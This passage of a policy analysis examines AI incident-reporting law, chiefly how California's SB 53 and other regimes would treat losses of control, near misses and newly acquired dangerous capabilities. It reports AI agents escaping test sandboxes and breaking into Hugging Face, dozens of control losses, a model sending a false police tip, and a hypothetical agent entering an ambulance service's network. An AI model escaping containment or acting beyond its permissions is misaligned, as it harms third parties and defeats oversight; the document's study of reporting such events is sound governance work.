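It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit a task or ensure human oversight. The definition does not require injury, financial loss or evidence of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, and so would the escape from the sandbox, even if the agents had done nothing afterwards.

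The document also distinguishes control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which the Office of Emergency Services' statement does not do. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. An attack by an AI system on another company can be both kinds of incident.

The word "uninstructed" in its definition excludes actions that an adversary has induced, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. An agent hijacked in this way could do what OpenAI's agents did, and it would not count as a control incident. The word "significant" also leaves room for disagreement.

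The agencies define an "SI control near-miss" as an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. This differs from a near miss in aviation. Such an event is close to a failure of control, whereas the lift passenger in the earlier example was close to an injury. A legislature that borrowed the federal definitions would get a very early warning, but it would first have to make the voluntary practices mandatory.

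### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, two days before the state released its plan, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices. Lecher reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties, while NPR reports that it wants monetary damages.

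NPR, the Los Angeles Times and Lecher do not mention a claim in the suit that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident. The suit is compatible with the Office of Emergency Services' view that the attack was not reportable, because a company can act unfairly or endanger the public without causing an incident that meets any of the four parts of SB 53's definition.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it called the attack a "warning shot". The state still has to prove the rest of its case. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that the company misled the public about the models' safety. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

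The state alleges that OpenAI told its investigators about more than 80 occasions in testing when the company had lost control of its agents. NPR reports that the state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. No court has tested the state's account.

OpenAI replied by accusing the state of singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. In its statement to NPR, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure of 80. OpenAI has a point about its competitors, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own systems, but their failures would not excuse OpenAI's own.

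If the figure is accurate and nobody was injured in any of those cases, SB 53's loss-of-control provision did not require OpenAI to report any of them. The state obtained the figure through an investigation it opened after the Hugging Face attack became public, and the Attorney General's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

The phrase "lost control" could describe very different events, so it is hard to judge how worrying the 80 cases are. An agent might have opened a file it was not supposed to read and stopped when the system denied it access to a second, or it might have operated inside a third party's server for a weekend. A statutory definition would determine how many of the 80 a developer had to report, but SB 53 does not yet contain one.

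## What a wider definition gains and what it costs

If the state's figure is right, a law that made every loss of control reportable would have required OpenAI alone to send California more than 80 reports, perhaps all about events that injured nobody. Such reports are valuable only if they help someone prevent later harm, and officials need time to read them.

### The argument from precursors

A precursor is an event or condition that could lead to a harm and appears before it. The case for making precursors reportable has four premises:

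1. Precursors are more frequent than harms, so an authority will usually see one first.
2. Precursors and harms share causes, so removing the cause of one helps to prevent the other.
3. Somebody notices the precursors and reports them.
4. Somebody acts on the reports in time.

A harm-based duty also relies on people noticing and acting, but a death is much harder to overlook than an odd entry in a log.

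### Heinrich's ratios

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers still draw these numbers as a pyramid.

Nobody seems to have Heinrich's original records, so later researchers cannot check his count. One ratio also probably couldn't fit every kind of accident, because touching a high-voltage line is much more likely to injure someone than tripping on a stair.

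The ratio also depends on what counts as harm. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, harmless incidents outnumbered those with major harm by more than 80 to 1, but those with any harm by only 4 or 5 to 1. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate by Shojania and colleagues (2001) that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm. This upper figure matches Heinrich's but does not confirm it.

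Still, the first premise needs only a rough imbalance, and there probably is one for loss of control. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Reports of injuries in such cases are hard to find.

### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

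The more serious dispute is about the second premise. Many managers took Heinrich's pyramid to mean that if they reduced minor accidents, deaths would fall in proportion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refinery processes were safe. But slips and cuts have different causes from explosions, so BP could infer little about the risk of an explosion from its injury rates.

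Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on Britain's railways and found that most types of cause accounted for similar proportions of each. Wei and Heim cite Jones and colleagues (1999) for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harm.

These findings are compatible with the Texas City case if the premise holds only for near misses of the same kind as the accident. The two flights that descended too early towards Dulles meet that condition, but a cut finger and a refinery explosion do not.

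For AI, a wider definition should therefore cover earlier steps towards a serious harm before it covers more types of minor trouble. An authority could read a thousand reports of chatbots inventing legal citations and learn almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Escapes from test environments are much closer to serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack. If the two had a common cause, a report on the breakout could have led someone to remove that cause before the attack.

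### Who notices, and who acts

Reporting rates vary widely. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer (2015), which estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Bird strikes often dent the aircraft, and at least ten other systems supplemented the main one. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with laws requiring people to report adverse reactions to vaccines.

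AI developers could do better than doctors because they can record everything their models do on the developers' own servers. But a person or an automated system has to read the records, and OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring fell short. According to The Next Web, the company has not said whether it will monitor models during training if California leaves SB 53 unchanged. A model that falsifies its logs would make precursors even harder to notice.

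Even a prompt report doesn't prevent harm if the recipient can't or won't act on it, as the collision in Washington showed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk, even after they find a substantial one in a system already in use.

California's November plan would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. Early reports would be more useful to an authority with that power.

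### A simple model of early warning

A small calculation shows how the premises interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real risk.

Suppose a danger produces a series of independent events. Each event causes harm with probability *p*. If it causes no harm, someone reports it with probability *r*.

Each event then has three possible results. It causes harm, with probability *p*; it causes no harm and someone reports it, with probability (1 − *p*)*r*; or it causes no harm and nobody reports it. In the last case nothing has changed, and everyone waits for the next event. So the chance that a report comes before the first harm is the report's share of the two results that end the wait:

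(1 − *p*)*r* / ((1 − *p*)*r* + *p*)

| Chance that an event causes harm (*p*) | Chance that someone reports a harmless event (*r*) | Chance of a report before the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | About 91% |
| 1% | 1% | About 50% |
| 50% | 10% | About 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

When harm is rare, reports can warn an authority before the first harm even if most harmless events go unreported. If one event in 100 causes harm and people report a tenth of the others, the authority receives a report before the first harm about 91 per cent of the time. If they report only a hundredth, the chance is about even.

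The last two rows are less encouraging. Even if every harmless event is reported, the chance of a warning cannot exceed 1 − *p*, the chance that the first event is harmless. Suppose a model can design a pathogen, and the first person to use it that way has a 90 per cent chance of causing harm. Perfect near-miss reporting would give a warning in only one case out of ten. A higher chance of warning would require evidence that existed before the first use.

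The share of covered events that cause a listed harm, *p*, also depends on which events the law covers. Suppose one in 50 escapes from a test network leads to a break-in at another company, and half of those break-ins cause a listed harm. If the law covers only break-ins, *p* is 50 per cent, and a reporting rate of 10 per cent gives a warning before the first harm about 9 per cent of the time. If it covers every escape, *p* is 1 per cent, and the same reporting rate gives a warning about 91 per cent of the time, because developers have many more chances to report before anyone is hurt.

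The model is too optimistic in several respects:

- **Developers differ.** Suppose half of developers report 20 per cent of harmless events and the other half report none. The average is still 10 per cent, but with *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of a warning about a danger at a randomly chosen developer falls from 91 to about 48 per cent.
- **Authorities ignore some reports.** If officials act on only one report in ten, a reporting rate of 10 per cent is worth no more than a rate of 1 per cent, and the chance of a useful warning is about even.
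- **Repairs take time.** If 20 more events occur before anyone fixes the problem, the chance of getting a report and completing the repair without harm is about 74 per cent in the first row of the table.

Independence is also a strong assumption for AI agents, because 700 agents joining the same attack don't give the developer 700 separate chances to notice it.

### Too many reports

The most common objection to a wide definition is that officials will not be able to find the reports that matter. If an authority receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 are useful, and takes four hours to assess each of the 1,000, it spends 4,000 hours a year on assessment, or 200 hours for every useful report.

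That is about two full-time jobs, which seems worthwhile if even one of the 20 useful reports prevents a serious accident. Delay is the greater danger. If the authority has only one analyst, who reads the reports in the order they arrive, about half will still be unread at the end of the year, including, on average, ten of the useful ones.

A quick first reading would cut the total to 650 hours if an analyst spent 15 minutes on each report and passed 100 on for a full assessment. If this first reading wrongly discarded four useful reports, analysts would spend about 41 hours for each of the remaining 16, instead of 200. Whether the time saved justifies losing the four reports depends on what they contained.

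The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that officials have trouble finding the signals they could act on. It also warns that a duty to report doesn't give the recipient the staff and procedures to respond. These arguments may be right, but the Forum is an industry group whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to file the reports.

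Bommasani and colleagues, who have no such obvious interest, also warn of "drowning signal in noise". They cite an estimate that a federal scheme requiring reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think its benefits are likely to be far greater.

The objection about workload is weaker against a law like SB 53, which applies to a small number of developers. If ten of them each had 80 losses of control to report, the state would receive 800 reports, which a small team could handle. A duty on every business that uses AI would produce far more. The workload depends on how many companies and how many kinds of events a law covers, and a legislature can widen one while keeping the other small.

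### Vague duties

Hazards are often harder to define than injuries, and companies may interpret an unclear definition differently. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the resulting reports would be hard to compare and would weaken confidence in the data.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a cyber reporting law that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

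Vague wording can also help companies avoid their duties. Wei and Heim give the example of the federal road safety regulator, which did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, and claimed that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

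But a hazard-based definition can be clearer than a harm-based one. A duty to report whenever an agent connects without permission to a computer outside its test environment requires no harm, and an engineer could usually apply it by reading a log. The third part of SB 53's definition requires an injury, but lawyers could still argue at length about whether the developer had lost control. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to write hazard-based triggers as lists of observable events than to wait for an injury.

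### Legal exposure

A developer may also fear that its report will become evidence against it. California's suit against OpenAI could add to that fear, because the state's allegations include losses of control that it says the company disclosed to investigators. Reports under SB 53 are not public, but they could presumably reach the Attorney General too.

According to Wei and Heim, a reporting system can aim to help people learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for them, and the two aims often call for opposite designs. Systems that pursue both are rare. Wei and Heim also find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them, because no harm has occurred.

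For companies, though, some fear of consequences can be useful. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred unsafe practices.

A legislature could bar prosecutors from using a developer's own report against it but still let them bring a case based on its logs, its employees' testimony or the victim's records. The developer could lose this protection if its report left out something important. This would give developers less reason to stay silent without excusing the original failure.

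The Frontier Model Forum raises a related concern, that companies will share less in voluntary exchanges if taking part could create a duty to report. Suppose one developer tells another about a prompt that defeats safeguards on both their models. The second developer might then have to report it, so its lawyers might prefer not to receive such warnings. But exempting everything companies learn through these exchanges would go too far, because a developer could then avoid reporting a danger by discussing it with competitors first. A better rule would base the duty on what a developer knows about its own model, regardless of how it found out, and allow enough time to check the warning.

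### Leaks of dangerous information

A detailed report might include the prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, or describe an unrepaired software flaw. An AI incident can involve both safety hazards and security vulnerabilities. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, while sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks.

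The text of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, provides some protection by requiring officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. But the decision is still theirs, and the requirement doesn't stop hackers from breaking into the state's computers. Bommasani and colleagues think developers can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk, but only if the government keeps it secure.

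The first notice can usually leave out the dangerous details. If a developer reports that its model gave correct instructions for a banned chemical in 3 of 40 attempts, the state learns that the problem is serious without the notice revealing any chemistry to someone who steals it. Officials with the right clearance could examine the prompts at the developer's office. The same precaution would be necessary under a harm-based law, since a report about a successful attack could show others how to repeat it.

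### Ways to limit the costs

Legislatures can reduce these costs without going back to a purely harm-based definition, but every remedy sacrifices something.

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | What the authority loses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity floor based on actual harm | Too many reports, vague duties | Near misses, however serious |
| Severity floor based on possible harm | Too many reports | Minor precursors, and some cases in which the developer underestimates the danger |
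| Tiers with different deadlines | Delay in reaching urgent reports | Time, if a developer puts an event in the wrong tier |
| Confidentiality | Leaks, damage to reputation | Scrutiny by the public and outside researchers |
| Limits on using reports in court | Legal exposure | Some deterrence and evidence |
| Compulsory core with a voluntary margin | Too many reports, vague duties | Whatever companies prefer not to share |

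A floor based on possible harm seems clearly better than one based on actual harm. It would exclude an agent that reads the wrong file on its own test machine but include one that enters a hospital's network and does no damage. But a legislature should not set the floor too high. In the example of escapes and break-ins, excluding harmless escapes would reduce the number of reports, but also the chance of a warning, from 91 to 9 per cent.

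Tiers would help officials reach the most urgent reports first, such as those about an agent that has entered an outside company's network. Wei and Heim suggest that phased reports, with a prompt first notice and details later, may suit severe AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns against deadlines that assume the developer has already found the cause.

Voluntary reporting is harder to rely on. NASA's system for pilots is the usual model, but Wei and Heim report that a similar programme for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, some of which later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical information. Unions help run the aviation system, but AI developers' employees have almost no unions. Close cooperation could also make a regulator too friendly to the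 companies it regulates.

AI developers already have one voluntary channel. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", including capabilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. But it began among the members, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. A developer could therefore warn its competitors about a dangerous capability without telling the government.

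### Where the proposals draw the line

The main proposals differ more over who should have to report near misses than over whether near misses are useful. The Frontier Model Forum wants compulsory reporting tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories" and considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and other precursors. Wei and Heim recommend that governments and industry consider ways to accept near-miss reports from employees, users, outside experts and the public. They note that such reporting is usually voluntary but could be compulsory. They call for more research and do not recommend a single definition for AI.

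Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews of the reports. They would require developers to report and let users report voluntarily. They point to California's data-breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

Under this plan, if the first definition covers only harms, the reports will contain few near misses, and officials who review them may see no reason to widen the definition. They would need to learn about near misses from other sources, such as users, researchers or the press. The Hugging Face attack became a reason to widen SB 53 because the companies disclosed it themselves.

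Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer that tests its product sufficiently before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from some reporting. This exemption would encourage testing, but it would work poorly for systems whose capabilities grow after release, because the earlier tests would not cover the new capabilities.

SB 53 began narrowly, as they recommended, though Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The Act requires an annual review of key definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should let an agency adjust which incidents are reportable, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change. This seems sensible for states too,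 provided the agency must give reasons and consult the companies first.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Reporting duties are a relatively mild response, because a report does not stop a developer from building or selling anything. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also identify how to triage incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

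After the Hugging Face attack, some companies called for broader duties. Hugging Face's chief executive asked on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI asked for a monitoring duty 18 days later.

According to CalMatters, California's plan would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They would have to disclose this even if no model had misbehaved. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, which he wants passed before he leaves office. A month is very little time to settle the meaning of "loss of control". Legislators could more easily agree on a short list of observable events, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into an outside computer or the theft of a model's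 weights, and let the Office of Emergency Services add to it by rule.

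## Which definitions would reveal a newly acquired capability

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the companies involved announced it. If an agent gradually becomes more dangerous after its release, there may be nothing to announce for months.

Suppose a company starts selling an AI agent in January that maintains office computer networks for law firms and shops. The agent keeps notes from one job to the next, and its developer retrains the underlying model every month on records of its work. Before release, the agent failed all 40 of the developer's tests of whether it could start with an ordinary employee's password and take control of a practice network resembling a hospital's or a water company's.

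By July it can complete 24 of them. It has spent six months finding and repairing badly set permissions, and its notes contain hundreds of methods that worked. The skill of finding these faults is equally useful for exploiting them.

In this example, the developer is a large frontier developer under SB 53 and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In January it told the AI Office that the risk was acceptable because the agent had failed these tasks. Under its published framework, 20 successes out of 40 counts as a dangerous level.

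### The agent at each of the five stages

1. **Capability unobserved.** In July the agent can complete the tasks, but nobody has repeated the test.
2. **Capability observed.** An engineer repeats the test and the agent completes 24 tasks. It has permission for everything it does.
3. **Control failure.** In a later test the agent finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to leave the practice network, and takes over another of the developer's servers. It changes nothing, and engineers find out the next morning.
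4. **Near miss.** While repairing a customer's network, the agent follows a forgotten connection into an ambulance service's dispatch computers. It is about to restart them when a technician there happens to notice and unplugs the connection. The agent has read no personal data.
5. **Harm.** Nobody notices. The dispatch computers stop for an hour, and a patient dies waiting for an ambulance.

Of two bills introduced in Congress in 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists certain capabilities as "reportable activity" in their own right. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* identifies the bill as H.R. 9477 and lists its status as introduced. The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the four parts of SB 53's definition but does not require death or injury in the parts on model weights and loss of control.

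In the table, "reportable" means the developer would have to tell an authority about the capability or an event that displays it. The entries in each column apply to a developer that has reported nothing earlier, and those for bills and repealed laws show what would be reportable if they were in force and covered the agent. The table omits Article 20 of the AI Act because the agent is probably not a high-risk system.

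| Definition or duty | 1. Unobserved | 2. Observed | 3. Control failure | 4. Near miss | 5. Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable | Reportable |
| EU Code, Model Report update | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
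| SB 53, critical safety incident (same in New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries and transparency reports | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| SB 53 as amended on 16 July 2025 | Not reportable | Reportable | Arguable | Arguable | Reportable |
| RAISE Act of 2025 (repealed) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
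| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable | Reportable | Reportable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |

### Why the answers differ

The engineer's discovery is clearly reportable under only three rows, and of those only the Model Report update is binding today. Even there, the answer would be "arguable" if the developer had relied in January on monitoring rather than on the agent's failures. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) found no broad American duty to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that had not already led to concrete harm.

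The discovery might appear in California's other reports, but only if the developer also used the agent on its own network and had assessed the risk, or if a later retraining counted as a substantial modification.

The FRONTIER Act mostly removes the harm requirement but would still miss the capability. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four triggers require no harm. The repeated test would not meet those three, because the agent took over a practice network as the engineer had asked, and nobody lost control of it, stole its weights or was deceived. The voluntary federal definition of a control incident described in the National Law Review would also miss the test, because it covers only uninstructed actions.

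Under SB 53, the developer might have to report the third stage but not the fourth, even though the fourth is a near miss that could have killed someone. In the third stage, the agent uses an administrator's password to leave the practice network for another of the developer's machines. The server records the wrong user, so a lawyer could argue that the agent has deceived the developer. In the fourth, the agent enters the ambulance service through an open connection, which involves no deception.

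The last cell for the 2025 RAISE Act is also surprising, because one death is far below the Act's threshold of 100 people. Even after the death, the developer would have to decide whether the event was evidence of an increased risk of harm on that scale.

Whether Commitment 9 of the Code would reveal a newly acquired capability depends on whether it covers a model's attack on someone else's computers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a developer may choose to report such an event even if its lawyers doubt that it has to.

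GovAI, an AI governance research group, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would settle many of the arguable cells in the third and fourth columns, but it would not obviously change the second column, because a successful test is neither an incident nor a near miss. California's built-in review of definitions would not help much either, because it covers only the terms that determine which models and developers fall under the Act and leaves out "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

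### A capability is a condition

Most of the definitions in the table require an event, such as a death or a theft, that happens on a particular day. The agent's new capability doesn't meet that requirement because it came from the gradual improvement of a working product. If someone had tested the agent every month, it might have completed 3 tasks in March, 11 in May and 24 in July, with no single day on which it became able to break into hospitals.

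The AI Incident Reporting Act's list of reportable activity includes "capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations", but its seven-day deadline starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". That wording is awkward because a capability isn't an event. A court would probably count from the day the developer learned of the capability, though the bill should make that clear.

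Another item in the same list, evidence that a model "has demonstrated the ability" to automate AI research, is easier to apply. A demonstration has a date, a record and usually a witness, so a developer can tell when its seven days began.

A near-miss rule doesn't solve the problem, because it requires no report until someone or something uses the capability. The agent might maintain law firms' networks for another year without entering anyone else's. A customer could then tell it to attack a hospital, and the first attempt might succeed. As the simple model of early warning showed, near-miss reports give no warning if the first event is harmful.

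The near-miss item in the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering an unused capability. It applies if a harm was "reasonably likely to occur" and was avoided only because of something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of intent. The agent arguably meets this test in July, since it could have attacked a hospital and no customer happened to want that. But a developer could reply that a harm nobody attempted was never reasonably likely.

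No reporting duty can cover the first column, because a developer can't report what nobody has observed. Even real events can go unnoticed for some time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police department heard about it in early October. Unlike that tip, a capability that the agent has never used may leave nothing for anyone to find later.

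Laws usually deal with dangerous conditions through inspection. Many countries, for example, require regular brake tests for cars. Brakes wear gradually, but each test gives a pass or fail on a specific date. A capability trigger would need a similar test for AI systems.

### Earlier attempts to make capabilities reportable

The United States briefly had a federal rule that required some AI developers to report red-team findings whether or not an incident had occurred. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to disclose what their red-teamers found, including biological and cyber threats and any capacity for self-replication. The order was in effect until January 2025.

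Most other proposals have called for voluntary reporting. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggested a national hub that would accept reports of dangerous capabilities as well as confirmed harms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) builds on FAS's work. Under its proposal, "finders", including developers' own testers, hired red-teamers, independent researchers and government evaluators, could send warnings to a coordinating agency. It proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because the two American agencies it considers for the role have no power to compel reports of AI incidents.

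*The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities. It argues that governments need to learn of a dangerous model before it is released or developed further, and that officials might not know the model exists if they can't see the development process.

Developers already use many of the terms that such a definition would need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every developer policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and promised to test whether models were approaching them. But these thresholds mainly determine what a developer does next, and don't necessarily oblige it to tell a government.

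Google DeepMind's framework says that if a model reaches a critical capability level that poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company will "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate government authorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this statement, gave it 50 per cent for information sharing because words such as "may" and "aim to" commit the company to little.

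The word "unmitigated" is a bigger problem. If the developer of the network agent had made the same promise and believed that its monitoring would stop any attack, it could withhold the July result without breaking the promise. An authority would probably want to know about the capability and judge the monitoring for itself.

### What the trigger would have to specify

To measure a capability in a way that others can repeat, the rule would need to specify the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time allowed. It should also require testing the product that customers use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the boundary of frontier AI shifts with tools, permissions and operating environments, so a test of the model alone could miss much of what the product can do.

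Memory makes this difficult. If the agent has 3,000 customers and keeps separate notes for each, there are in effect 3,000 slightly different agents. A copy without notes would show none of what the others have learned. Testing the copies with the longest histories would reveal the most, but their notes contain law firms' confidential information. The developer could instead keep a few copies working on its own networks from the day of release and test those.

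Monthly retraining creates another difficulty, because the agent may remember the answers if the retraining records include earlier tests. Some test tasks would have to stay out of the training data.

The developer's score of zero in January does not establish that the capability was absent, because an agent with a 7 per cent chance of completing each task would still fail all 40 about one time in 20. A baseline taken at release should record the number of attempts and how hard the testers tried. The developer should also keep a working copy of the released version so that it can retest that version and compare the results with later scores.

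The AI Incident Reporting Act sets its threshold for dangerous capabilities in words, not numbers. A cyber capability counts if it works at a "scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Two developers could easily read this differently. Developers had also provided few numbers for the Act to copy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* found in July 2025 that xAI's framework was the only one to name the benchmarks it would use, and that xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

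*The Closing Window* warns that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, which makes it hard to set clear red lines. This is a strong argument against banning a product because of a single test score, but a weaker one against requiring a report, because a mistaken report takes a few days of work and the developer can explain in it why the score exaggerates the danger. An agency could set a rough threshold score for each class of tasks and change it as the tests improved.

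The threshold should determine when a report is due, but the law should also cover systems that have not reached it. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Secretary would designate covered models, giving "particular weight" to whether a model is already capable of reportable activity or presents a significant risk of it. The network agent failed every test in January, so the Secretary might reasonably not have designated its model. Its developer would then have had no duty to report in July.

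A July 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate avoids this by defining frontier models to include any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerously high performance. That may be too broad, since someone could modify almost any capable model to do something dangerous. Coverage based on computing power, as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, is cruder but doesn't depend on predicting what a system will learn.

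The AI Incident Reporting Act applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that there is something to report. This standard is easier to apply to a test result than to a customer's complaint that the agent got into the firm's payroll system. The agent might have a dangerous capability, or the system might have had a very weak password. One solution is to require developers that receive credible evidence from a log, a customer or a researcher to repeat the relevant test within, say, 14 days, and to report if the score reaches the threshold.

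The trigger needs **a duty to retest**, because without one the rest of it may never apply. A test after every retraining or new tool would catch capabilities that come from the developer's deliberate changes. The agent's notes grow even if the developer changes nothing, so the rule also needs tests at a fixed interval. With a test every three months, the average delay between gaining a capability and being tested for it would be about six weeks.

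Current rules partly cover newly acquired capabilities. Signatories to the EU Code can skip a six-monthly update if a model's capabilities have not changed, but a developer can hardly know that without testing. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as "adding a new feature", if it necessitates a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Launching a memory function would fit this definition better than it fits SB 53. Monthly retraining fits it less well, because the developer deploys the model as before, and six months of accumulated notes may not fit at all. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explains that a new Commerce official would have 180 days to set criteria for such modifications, so the official could still include retraining and memory.

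A trigger combining these elements might require a developer to report within seven days of learning that a released system can complete at least half of a listed class of dangerous tasks, whether or not it could already do so at release. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after each retraining or new tool, and at least every three months.

### Three results to test the trigger on

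The network agent completed none of the tasks in January and 24 in July under the same conditions. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference, so the developer clearly has to report the result.

The developer could make the report more useful by also testing the July version with empty notes. If it then completes only 9 tasks, much of its ability comes from the notes, and limiting them would be a quick way to reduce the danger. If it still completes 23, the developer needs to look at the retraining instead.

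Suppose a different agent has not changed since January. It scores 0 in July as well, until an outside researcher writes a better program for prompting it. With this program, the agent completes 22 tasks. The developer then tries the program on the copy it saved in January, which completes 21.

The system has gained no capabilities since release, so a rule about newly acquired capabilities would not apply. The sample trigger would apply, because it depends only on what the system can do. I think this is the right result, since any customer who copies the researcher's program can now break into a hospital. The report should say that the January baseline was wrong, and the authority would also want to know whether the same is true of other models that passed similar tests. A developer that tested honestly in January should face no penalty for the mistake.

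The AI Incident Reporting Act's item on cyber capabilities does not require the capability to be new, so it could cover the researcher's discovery. By contrast, its item on automated AI research covers only what a model demonstrates "when unprompted", which might exclude an ability that appeared only after somebody found a better prompt.

The hardest case is random variation in scores. Suppose a third agent always has a 45 per cent chance of completing each task, but scores 17 in April and 22 in July. The July score is over the threshold of 20, so the agent appears to have improved.

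This agent will complete 18 tasks on average, but by luck alone it will score 20 or more in about 32 per cent of tests. If the developer tests it four times a year, there is about a 78 per cent chance that at least one result will reach the threshold. So requiring frequent tests, which is necessary for catching real gains, also produces more false alarms.

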